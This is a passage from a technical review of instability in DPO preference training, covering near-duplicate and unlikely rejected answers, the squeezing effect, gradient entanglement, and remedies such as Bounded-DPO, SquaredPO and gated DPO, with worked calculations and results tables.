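Every setting beat SimPO. Ordinary DPO scored 1.551 with batches of 32, about the same as SimPO. Discarding one pair in eight gave the best result in each row. Discarding more lowered the score, so some of the hard pairs were apparently worth keeping. With $\tau = 1.0$ and $q = 4$, RAPPO also reduced toxic outputs from DPO's 6.30% to 2.28%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it raised the helpfulness score by 34.8% over DPO and lowered the harmlessness score by 21.0%. The abstract presents the lower harmlessness score as a gain, so a lower number presumably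 means less harm.

The choice of threshold made little difference, which isn't surprising, because moving $\tau$ from 0.8 to 1.2 shifts the cutoff by only 0.4 in log-probability, while whole answers often differ by much more. Length alone can make a pair count as unaligned. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a chosen answer of 100 tokens is about a million times less likely than a rejected one of 80 tokens, whatever the answers contain. Filtering by CHES score would tend to keep such a pair, because that score is highest when the rejected answer is longer.

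RAPPO could remove near-duplicates indirectly, even though it doesn't compare the two answers' contents. Near-duplicates gain margin slowly, so their loss stays close to 0.693 while the loss on better-separated pairs falls. They would therefore rank near the top of the unaligned group whenever the reference model favours the rejected answer. Mislabelled pairs should rank higher still, because the model learns from the other pairs to prefer the answer labelled as rejected. The improvement may come from removing mislabelled pairs, near-duplicates or both. A filter that discarded the same number of pairs at random would be a useful comparison, since neither DPO nor SimPO discards any.

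Pang and colleagues, who found that pairs with small rating gaps stalled training, keep these hard pairs but don't use DPO on them. Their method, MixDPO, orders the data from large rating gaps to small ones. It uses DPO on the easy, large-gap pairs, then switches to supervised learning for the hard ones, so that the model learns only from the chosen answer.

Switching to a supervised loss addresses both explanations for the problem. Supervised learning never subtracts the rejected answer's gradient, so that answer can't lower the chosen answer's probability. If the label is wrong, the model only learns to imitate an answer that is almost as good. Ordering the pairs wouldn't have these effects by itself, although it does let the model learn the clear cases before the doubtful ones.

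But supervised learning doesn't use the rejected answer, so it loses the contrast that makes a close pair attractive. In the PACE experiments, supervised training on the corrected solutions scored 11.0, half of DPO's score with the same kind of data and well below the model's 17.9 before training. Poor settings may explain part of that result, but it suggests that MixDPO's approach works better for pairs of equally good answers than for pairs in which one answer contains a definite error. Both kinds of pair can have a small rating gap, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

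### Varying the gap and the quality of the chosen answer

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the reward gap more systematically. They sampled many answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. The usual method of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest worked less well as the number of samples grew. A rejected answer about two standard deviations below the prompt's average reward gave better results than the lowest-scoring one.

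This is still a large gap. If rewards followed a normal distribution, the worst of 5 samples would be about 1.2 standard deviations below the average, the worst of 30 about 2.0 and the worst of 200 about 2.7. With only a handful of samples, even the lowest-scoring answer tends to be closer to the average than the recommended distance. The finding is evidence against using extremely bad rejected answers, which can be incoherent or off-topic, but it does not support using near-ties. All the answers came from the same model, so the comparison keeps the source of the rejected answers constant.

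Cai and colleagues instead vary the source of the rejected answers. As the title *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* indicates, they favour answers from smaller models. These are off-policy for a larger model, so this conclusion conflicts with the counselling study's case for using only the model's own failures. It also doesn't directly establish how close a rejected answer should be to the chosen one, because a small model can make a subtle slip or miss the point entirely.

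A study that widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers by improving the chosen ones changes both the gap and the quality of the chosen answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has a relatively limited effect. On their account, greater contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen answer.

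This bears on the comparison between PACE and DPO-R1, because their chosen answers also differ. DPO-R1's verifier sometimes accepts a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. If a model solves a problem correctly with probability $\alpha$ and the verifier accepts a wrong solution with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that an accepted solution is actually wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

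If 10% of incorrect solutions are accepted ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), false positives make up 9% of accepted solutions when the model solves half of its attempts and 66% when it solves one in twenty. Sampling more solutions adds more of these difficult problems to the training data. Human experts judged 28% of accepted solutions to be false positives when two attempts were enough to produce a pair, but 49% when it took five to eight.

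PACE's advantage over heavy sampling could therefore come from cleaner chosen answers instead of closer rejected ones. A test with 5,000 pairs for every method supports this idea only weakly. PACE scored 21.9, while DPO-R1 scored between 21.3 and 21.4 whether it used 2 samples or 16, although Rao and colleagues write that performance regressed at 16. If the additional false positives did much damage, DPO-R1's score should have fallen at 16 samples.

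Deliberate label noise had a much larger effect. Rao and colleagues replaced the correct final answer with "0" in 20% of the problems. Over four rounds, DPO-R1 with two samples fell from 20.0 to 12.7, while PACE rose from 18.3 to 20.4. PACE's corrected pairs did not destabilize training here, and they may have steadied it, since PACE also starts from two samples per problem. Another possible explanation is that PACE checks its corrections and can reject a solution whose reasoning doesn't lead to the false answer.

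The counselling study shows that both sides of a pair can matter. Chen, Shen and Tang attribute the model's weaker focus on the client's goal to the penalty on confrontation. But supervised training on the chosen replies alone reduced the win rate on that measure to 35.2%, below the 40.0% after DPO, so the chosen replies may have been less persistent than the model's own. Yet DPO with rejected replies that abandon the goal kept the win rate at 51.8%. The choice of rejected replies evidently offset a weakness in the chosen ones, an effect that would not appear in a study of the quality of chosen replies alone.

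## Evidence that dissimilar rejected answers cause instability too

In the counselling study, the model seemed to learn little from scripted replies that it would never have given. A competing explanation of instability is that such answers do harm, because training breaks down when DPO keeps lowering the probability of answers that are already unlikely, whether or not they resemble the chosen answer. If that is the main cause, near-duplicate pairs should be among the safer ones.

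### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, starts with a model that picks a single token, with a fixed hidden embedding $h$ and trainable unembeddings. Suppose for now that there is no chosen answer and each step only pushes the rejected token down. If the tokens have probabilities $p_i$ and the rejected one has $p_-$, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_- = -c\,(1-p_-), \qquad \Delta z_i = c\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token}$$

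where $c$ is the step size times $\lVert h \rVert^2$. Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. The table shows the result for four tokens with $c = 1$.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
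| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, lowers its probability by less than 0.01. Yet A's probability rises by 0.10, and nearly all of that comes from B and C, which the update didn't target. If the update pushes down A instead, B, C and D all gain probability.

For a small step, the log-probability of token $i$ changes by $c\,(p_i + p_- - \sum_j p_j^2)$, so the token gains only if $p_i + p_-$ exceeds the sum of squares, which is 0.538 here. When D is rejected, only A gains, since its $p_i + p_-$ is 0.71, whereas every other token gains when A is rejected. A's gain from pushing down D is the squeezing effect, which, according to Ren, is more severe when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected output is very unlikely.

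DPO, however, also pushes a chosen token up. If both tokens follow the same text, the two updates add up to

$$\Delta z_+ = c, \qquad \Delta z_- = -c, \qquad \Delta z_i = 0 \ \text{ for every other token}$$

The terms proportional to $p_i$ cancel. When B is the chosen token and D the rejected one, the log-probability of B rises by $0.81c$, that of D falls by $1.19c$, and those of A and C each fall by $0.19c$. A's high probability therefore gives it no advantage. Razin and colleagues raised this objection, and Ren accepts it for a single step in a shared context.

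Ren replies that long answers soon stop sharing a context. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the cancellation is complete only at the first token where they differ. After that, each answer's tokens follow different text, so the squeezing from the rejected answer can accumulate. This implies that near-duplicates should suffer less from squeezing, because their contexts stay similar and much of the cancellation should remain.

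A toy experiment supports the reply. Ren trained a model with a 16-token vocabulary to predict each token from the previous one, using random chosen and rejected sequences of equal length. Training on the chosen sequences alone flattened the model's predictions. Adding equally strong updates to lower the probability of the rejected sequences made the predictions more peaked. Since neither set of sequences had a pattern to learn, the peaks must have come from these added updates. But the updates had a fixed strength, whereas DPO's weighting would have shrunk them as the margin grew.

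### Answers that nobody trained on

Ren trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. After ten passes of supervised fine-tuning, most of these answers lost probability much faster under DPO than under further fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Even ungrammatical strings that resembled neither the chosen nor the rejected answer lost probability quickly.

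One string's log-probability rose. Ren built this string by feeding the model the chosen answer and recording the model's most likely next token at each position. The rise shows that the model's predictions became more peaked, but not that the model would write the string. Each token was predicted from the preceding text of the chosen answer, not of the string, so the string need not even be grammatical.

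Ren explains the fall in a chosen answer's probability as the sum of three influences. Training on the chosen answer pushes it up. Training on the rejected answer to the same prompt pushes it down, though usually by less. The rejected answers to all the other prompts each push it down slightly through the squeezing effect, and over a whole dataset these small pushes can outweigh the upward one. The assumption that the pair's own rejected answer has a weaker effect than the chosen answer is reasonable for typical chat data, but it fails under gradient entanglement, when the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeds $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$. The explanation therefore covers pairs that are not too close, and it provides no evidence that close pairs are safe.

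The Pythia-410M run in *Gradient-Gated DPO* is a more extreme case. The chosen answers lost 11.90 in log-probability, while the most likely output gained 5.85. Unrelated texts, including scrambled words and answers to other questions, lost 27.55 on average, slightly more than the 26.35 lost by the rejected answers. A general shift of probability towards the top predictions explains such a broad fall, whereas similarity within pairs doesn't readily explain it.

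The size of the effect is less certain. In a separate test of settings on the same model, with the same stated budget of 5,001 pairs and five passes, the chosen answers lost only 4.84 under ordinary DPO. Among the larger models, chosen answers lost 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B on the same data but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, and they gained 1.13 with LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback. The small model's collapse is therefore not an inevitable result of the DPO loss.

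### Two attempts to remove the cause

If unlikely rejected answers cause the instability, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren tested this by including the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned normally, winning about 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude, and the other answers that Ren tracked lost probability more slowly.

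The same preparation was less successful in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. With Pythia-410M, it reduced the loss on unrelated texts from 27.55 to 20.27, as the squeezing account predicts, but the chosen answers still lost 12.20, slightly more than without the preparation. The additional fine-tuning may not have raised the likelihood of the rejected answers enough, or something other than their low likelihood may have pulled the chosen answers down.

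The method that gives the paper its name acts during DPO instead. It multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a gate

$$\gamma = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current model gives the rejected answer's tokens. At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. At $s = 0.05$ it is 0.08, so DPO nearly stops pushing the answer down. With this gate, the chosen answers gained 1.17 on Pythia-410M and the unrelated texts lost only 1.42. Chosen answers gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

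This looks like strong support for the squeezing account, but the gate also weakens gradient entanglement. An appendix to *Gradient-Gated DPO* gives the first-order change in the chosen answer's log-probability, which is proportional to

$$\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - \gamma\,\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$$

In the earlier example with $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 = 4$ and an inner product of 5, the chosen answer changed by 4 − 5 = −1. A gate of 0.5 makes that change 4 − 2.5 = +1.5, so the gate would protect the chosen answer even if similarity were the only problem. In the test of settings, the gate closed substantially on about 40% of pairs. A useful control would apply the same reduction to a random 40% of pairs. If that worked equally well, the low likelihood of the rejected answers would not explain the improvement.

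The gate can also stay open for an unlikely answer whose wording is close to the chosen answer's. Suppose a chosen answer has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and an edit replaces a token of probability 0.5 with a token of probability 0.000001. The answer becomes 500,000 times less likely, but $s$ falls only from 0.37 to 0.26, and the gate stays open.

### Image descriptions and easy negatives

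Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply the squeezing account to vision-language models. They trace instability to easy negatives, such as captions that are obviously wrong or that the model would almost never produce. They argue that a pair with an easy negative can have a negligible loss and still produce a large, misdirected gradient, because the weight DPO gives the pair doesn't shrink fast enough.

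The arithmetic of the loss doesn't support this part of the argument. Zhang and colleagues point to pairs with $\sigma(m)$ between 0.8 and 0.99. At 0.9, the loss is 0.105 and the weight is 0.1, compared with 0.693 and 0.5 at the start of training, so both have shrunk by similar proportions. A better argument for the same conclusion is that every pair starts with the same weight, so DPO at first pushes down an already extremely unlikely caption as hard as a plausible mistake.

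Their remedy, Cooling-Weighted DPO (CW-DPO), starts with a modified fine-tuning stage. It then multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a weight that shrinks as the answer's average log-probability per token falls, much like the gate above. The table gives results for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, averaged over five runs. The first three rows use CIDEr, a measure of how well a caption matches human ones, and the last two give percentage accuracy on general tests of image understanding.

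| Benchmark | Untrained | Supervised | DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 128.8 | 136.5 | 136.9 | 142.6 |
| Flickr30k | 78.9 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| NoCaps | 116.2 | 120.4 | 118.9 | 123.6 |
| MMMU | 70.2 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.6 |
| MMBench | 84.9 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 89.6 |

Ordinary DPO did worse than supervised training on three of the five benchmarks but never fell below the untrained model, so its scores are disappointing but don't show a collapse. Zhang and colleagues credit most of CW-DPO's improvement to the weight on rejected answers. The role of the first stage is harder to interpret. They intend it to keep the probability of rejected answers from falling too early, but their written penalty applies when those answers are too likely, which would lower their probability.

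*Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, the version that Zhang, Cai and colleagues published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes the second-stage pairs as having fine-grained errors. In one example, the caption "Two men are playing poker" is paired with "Two women are playing poker". The study attributes instability to easy negatives, yet it obtained its best results partly from pairs with nearly identical wording. This suggests that such pairs can be useful when the method protects against over-suppression, though the researchers didn't compare them with distant pairs under otherwise identical conditions.

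### Rejected answers that start out unlikely

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, varied how likely the answers were before training. The three Ds of the title are a drastic drop in the rejected answers' likelihood, a degradation of DPO into mere suppression, and a dispersion of probability to answers outside the data. Their theory begins with the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities, which satisfy

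$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the chosen answer has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability, $\pi^-$, as to the chosen answer's. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi^-$ grows without limit (for $\beta < 1$), while the derivative with respect to the chosen answer's probability approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops guiding the chosen answer and only suppresses the rejected one.

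But training updates the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. Multiplying each derivative by its own probability gives the sensitivity to the log-probability, which has the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, for both answers, as in the gradient from the first section. Much of the apparent explosion comes from measuring on a scale where a tiny probability can only fall by a tiny amount. The derivatives therefore don't establish that rejected answers dominate the parameter update.

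Yan and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible answers: four chosen, four rejected and two that never appeared in the data. When the chosen and rejected answers all started at a probability of 0.12, the probabilities of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while those of the unseen answers rose. They then repeated the training with the chosen answers, the rejected answers or both starting at 0.02. The problems were mildest when both started at 0.12, with the correct answer peaking at about 0.6.

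The answers in this toy model are single outputs without words, so similar wording can't have caused the decline. The squeezing effect doesn't fully explain it, because that effect should move probability to the most likely output, and here the unseen answers gained probability while the chosen ones lost it. Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen output can't lose probability when there is only one prompt and the hidden embeddings are fixed, so the decline must have come through the hidden layers or from pairs on other prompts. The network also made up to 2,000 passes over its data, far more than any normal DPO run.

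Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. The on-policy answers were the best and worst of eight samples from the model being trained. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
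|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Replacing only the rejected answers lowered the 13B model's score by 8.8 points and left it worse than before DPO, while replacing only the chosen answers lowered it by 4.2. This fits the view that unlikely rejected answers do damage. The 33B model doesn't show this pattern, since replacing either set alone lowered its score by about 3 points and replacing both lowered it by less than 1. The source of an answer also affects its style, its length and the kind of mistakes in it, so even the 13B result can't isolate the effect of likelihood.

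Yan and colleagues' explanation also involves more than likelihood. They expect the chosen answer's likelihood to fall along with the rejected one's because the two answers "often share many similar tokens and patterns". Their explanation therefore depends on both an over-suppressed rejected answer and some similarity between the answers, which spreads the suppression to the chosen one.

### Many rejected answers to one prompt

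Easy negatives can also cause problems in another way in recommendation systems. A language model that recommends music or books can learn from one item the user chose and many the user skipped. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DMPO, a version of DPO that averages the log-ratios of all the rejected items and compares this average with the chosen item's log-ratio.

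In the experiments, using a few rejected items per prompt improved accuracy, but using many reduced it. On LastFM, a music dataset, the model trained with one rejected item per prompt picked the right item from a list of 21 in 62.2% of cases. Accuracy was 63.3% with three rejected items and 58.5% with 15. The training loss kept falling during the runs that did worse, while the share of rejected items with a probability at least as high as the chosen item's rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

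Hu and colleagues point out that when nearly all the rejected items are easy, their gradients make up nearly all of the average. A further problem is that the loss gives all the items one shared margin and therefore one weight. For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, as in their experiments, and the chosen item's log-ratio is 0. Fourteen easy items have fallen to −5, while one close item has wrongly risen to +1. The rejected items' average log-ratio is −4.6, so the margin is 4.6, the loss is 0.01 and the weight is 0.01. In a pair by itself, the close item would have a margin of −1, a loss of 1.31 and a weight of 0.73, so including the easy items makes the loss misleadingly low and almost eliminates the correction of the one real mistake.

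Their method, DynamicPO, trains on the rejected items that the model considers more likely than the chosen one. If there are none, it uses the group of rejected items with the highest likelihoods. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each item. With 15 rejected items available, it used an average of 3.4 and raised accuracy on LastFM from 58.5% to 66.6%. Without the selection step, accuracy was only 58.8%, so selection accounts for nearly all of the gain. The LastFM test set has about 122 cases, and the drop in accuracy when going from three rejected items to 15 amounts to about six cases. The gain on Goodreads, from 53.5% to 67.3%, is more reliable because it was measured on about 600 cases.

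These results favour close rejected answers, but closeness here means similar likelihood, and two items with similar likelihoods can have very different titles. The failure is that easy rejected items can switch off learning from close ones; the experiments don't show whether the chosen items lost probability. The failure also depends on how the loss combines the items. Results with S-DPO, another loss for several rejected answers, improved steadily as the number of rejected items rose from one to 19. Ordinary DPO gives every pair its own margin, so an easy pair can't switch off learning from a close one, although it can still take up space in the batch.

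### Two causes, or two stages of training?

The two accounts could describe different stages of training. Entanglement can lower the probability of a chosen answer at the first step, while squeezing should get worse as rejected answers become less likely. Zhang and colleagues argue that most rejected answers eventually become easy negatives, and near-duplicates could too.

A near-duplicate rejected answer would keep more of its weight than a dissimilar one after becoming extremely unlikely. Suppose the chosen answer's log-ratio has fallen to −20 and the rejected one's to −24. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.4 and the weight is 0.40, so DPO still pushes strongly against the rejected answer. If the chosen answer's log-ratio had stayed at 0, the margin would be 2.4 and the weight only 0.08. However, the similar contexts in a near-duplicate pair should cancel much of the squeezing. Which effect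 is larger depends on how quickly the model's hidden embeddings diverge after the edit, and none of these studies measured that.

Timing alone can't separate the accounts, because an off-policy rejected answer may be very unlikely from the start. Other measurements would be more useful:

| Measurement | If closeness is the cause | If unlikely rejected answers are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of the pair's gradients | Exceeds $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$ before the chosen answer falls | Can stay below it |
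| Training on one pair alone | The chosen answer still falls | The fall is much smaller without the other pairs |
| Log-probability of unrelated text | No general fall expected | Falls widely while the top predictions gain |
| Making rejected answers likelier before DPO | Little benefit | The chosen answers fall less |

Existing results are mixed on whether the squeezing effect causes the loss of probability. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen words lost probability when the model trained on a single pair of one-word answers. The two words share a context, so the squeezing terms cancel in each step, and the squeezing effect as Ren derives it can't be the direct cause. In the Pythia run, however, the likelihood of unrelated text fell broadly, which suggests squeezing. Raising the rejected answers' likelihood beforehand helped the unrelated text in that run but not the chosen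 answers.

Neither set of experiments rules out the other cause. The pairs with the highest CHES scores often had long rejected answers, and a long answer usually has a low total log-probability, so part of the apparent effect of similarity could be an effect of low likelihood. Ren and *Gradient-Gated DPO* didn't sort their pairs by similarity, so close pairs could have contributed to the falls they measured. The very low training losses in the medical runs with random wrong options are also ambiguous.

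A direct test would vary closeness and likelihood separately while keeping the prompts, the chosen answers and the length of the rejected answers fixed. If the chosen answer is "Take 5 mg twice a day", then "Take 50 mg twice a day" is close in wording and fairly likely, while "Take 5 kg twice a day" is just as close but very unlikely. The test would also need two wrong instructions in different wording, one plausible and one bizarre. If the chosen answer's probability fell with both close alternatives, closeness would be the better explanation. If it fell with "5 kg" and the bizarre instruction, low likelihood would be. If it fell only with "5 kg", that would mean the damage requires both closeness and low likelihood.

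## Tests of changes to the loss and the update

Each proposed remedy for instability also tests what causes it. If similarity between the two answers makes the chosen one less likely, a change that blocks this effect should help most on near-duplicate pairs. An average benchmark score can't show this because it mixes near-duplicate pairs with more distant ones, but the one-step formulas predict how a change would affect a single near-duplicate pair.

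The calculations below reuse the earlier pair, whose chosen answer has a gradient of length 10. The edit that produces the rejected answer adds a difference $e$ to this gradient, where $e$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the chosen answer's gradient. In units of $C$, ordinary DPO lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 6, so the gap widens by 1.

### Raising the chosen answer directly

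The simplest remedy adds a supervised term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

To first order, this term changes the chosen answer's log-probability by $\eta\alpha\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. A large enough $\alpha$ will therefore keep that log-probability from falling.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, report that supervised terms stop models from collapsing on mathematical preference data but do poorly on several chat and question-answering benchmarks. For the chat results, they cite the paper that introduced SimPO. They blame the collapse on the many near-duplicate pairs in mathematical datasets, some of which differ by a single token.

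In an example from Mao and colleagues, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. They put the gap between the log-probabilities at 1.2, apparently using base-10 logarithms, but it is 2.77 with the natural logarithms of the DPO loss. If the reference model rated both tokens equally, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.28 and the gradient weight is 0.43. That is close to the starting weight of 0.5, so DPO would keep widening the gap almost as strongly as at the start, although the model already prefers the correct token. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would cut the weight to 0.06, but Mao and colleagues expect this to cause underfitting on pairs with less overlap.

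A supervised term has a side effect on such pairs. The table shows the first step for the example pair at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −5 | −6 | +1 |
| DPO with $\alpha = 0.005$ | +5 | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with $\alpha = 0.05$ | +95 | +99 | −4 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, both answers become more likely, but the rejected one gains more because its gradient extends slightly further in the direction of the chosen answer's gradient. The model learns to write this kind of answer but gets worse at telling right versions from wrong ones. For this pair, the chosen answer becomes more likely if $\alpha$ is above 0.0025, but the gap between the two answers widens only if $\alpha$ is below 0.01. If $e$ is ten times shorter, both limits are ten times lower, so a value that suits one pair can be wrong for another. This could partly explain why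 supervised terms prevent collapse without improving the model's answers, although it doesn't explain why chat suffers more than mathematics.

*Rethinking DPO* also describes the choice of $\alpha$ as delicate. The chosen answer's gradient has a total coefficient of $\beta\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. The DPO part, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while the supervised part, $\alpha$, stays fixed and so makes up more of the total. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised part is already 20 times as large as the DPO part at the first step. In the paper's plots of the loss for different probabilities of the two answers, $\alpha$ values of 0.1 or less left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, 1 looked reasonable, and 10 pulled the model far from its reference.

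These numbers depend on whether the code sums or averages the loss over an answer's tokens. In *Every FLOP Counts*, a report on language models from Ant Group, the Ling Team (2025) used a supervised term with a weight of 0.05 to keep the chosen answers' probabilities from falling. If the code averages that term over tokens, a weight of 0.05 on a 200-token answer is equivalent to a weight of only 0.00025 in the formula above, which is too small to protect the chosen answer in the example.

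DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, adds help only when the chosen answer needs it. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than at the start:

$$m' = m - \lambda\beta \max\left(0,\; -\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right)$$

*Rethinking DPO* objects that the loss can still approach zero if the rejected answer's probability does, whatever positive probability the chosen answer has. This is true of where training could end, but the penalty also changes the updates during training. Once the chosen answer falls below its starting probability, the penalty multiplies its gradient by $1 + \lambda$, and in the example any $\lambda$ above 0.05 is enough to reverse the fall.

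### Limiting the push on the rejected answer

Bounded-DPO, the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, replaces the current model's probability of the rejected answer with a mixture of the current and reference models:

$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

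The second logarithm can't drop below $\log(1-\lambda)$, even if the rejected answer's probability falls to zero. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, lowering that probability can therefore add at most 0.069 to the margin. Any further increase has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability.

This also limits how far the chosen answer's probability can fall. If training on a single pair never increases the loss, the margin stays at or above zero. The first logarithm is then at least as large as the second, so the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it loses at most half. The guarantee doesn't hold for a dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

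At the first step, Bounded-DPO multiplies the rejected answer's gradient by $\lambda$. For the example pair and $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 47.5, but the rejected one's rises by 49.5, so the gap between them narrows. In ordinary DPO, the two gradients nearly cancel, leaving the small difference that the model should learn from the pair. Halving the rejected answer's gradient leaves about half of the chosen answer's gradient uncancelled, and this remainder is much larger than that difference. The chosen answer's log-probability rises and the gap widens, as intended, only when $\lambda$ is between 0.83 and 0.95.

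Other methods that weaken the rejected answer's gradient, including the gate in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, can also have this effect. A rise in the chosen answer's probability is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to distinguish the answers in a near-duplicate pair. The toy task in *Rethinking DPO* can't settle this for real text, because it has only four prompts with four possible answers each, and the answers contain no words that could overlap.

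Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a function $f$, the penalty on one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(\rho_y), \qquad \rho_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty has $f(t) = t\log t$. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues show that a DPO-like loss requires only that the slope of $f$ go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero (for functions whose slope has a limit there). This condition ensures that every answer keeps some probability.

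To resist displacement, they also require $f$ to have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. The requirement is there because the derivation gives the same loss whether the penalty covers every possible answer or only those in the dataset. If it covers only the dataset, and an answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solution lowers the ratios of the dataset's answers to the value where $f$ is smallest, or below it. For $t \log t$ that value is about 0.37, so the chosen and rejected answers would both lose at least 63% of their probability. This argument applies to any pair, however different its answers, so it gives no reason to expect a special problem with near-duplicates.

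Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta\left(\frac{\log \rho^+}{\rho^+} - \frac{\log \rho^-}{\rho^-}\right)$$

SquaredPO's first update is the same as DPO's, so the chosen answer in the example still falls by 5. Later updates differ. If the chosen answer's log-ratio is −2 and the rejected one's is −2.4, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ has a margin of 0.04 and a weight of 0.49, while SquaredPO has a margin of 1.17 and a weight of 0.24. SquaredPO's weight shrinks much sooner as a small gap opens between two falling answers, which should eventually stop the shared fall. Until then the fall may speed up, because dividing by $\rho$ also strengthens the push on each answer as it becomes less likely, and the rejected one gets the stronger push.

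The formula also discourages large increases in the chosen answer's probability, because $(\log \rho)/\rho$ peaks at 0.37 when $\rho = 2.7$ and then falls, which reduces the margin. A large margin must therefore come mostly from making the rejected answer less likely in SquaredPO, and from making the chosen answer more likely in Bounded-DPO.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over pairs of summaries. They report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO. They measured the chosen answers' log-ratios over the whole training set, without separating close pairs from distant ones.

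Mao and colleagues instead use a loss that does not compare the two answers, called bidirectional negative feedback (BNF). When training lowers a token's probability $\pi$ through its log-likelihood, the gradient on the token's logit has size $1 - \pi$, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. With BNF, the gradient shrinks as training moves the probability, whether up or down. If the reference model gives a rejected token a probability of 0.5, the BNF gradient has size 0.5 at the start and 0.05 once the probability has fallen to 0.05, before dividing by the answer's length. The log-likelihood gradient would be 0.95 at that point.

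BNF matched the best methods on two question-answering benchmarks, and its scores on four reasoning benchmarks fell less than those of DPO or SimPO. That fits the claim that BNF prevents damage on mathematics, but the experiment compared kinds of benchmark and did not compare similar pairs with dissimilar ones. When the loss is divided by answer length, the pushes on the shared opening of two near-duplicates cancel only if the answers are equally long. If the chosen answer is longer, the opening loses probability.

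### Training only on the text that differs

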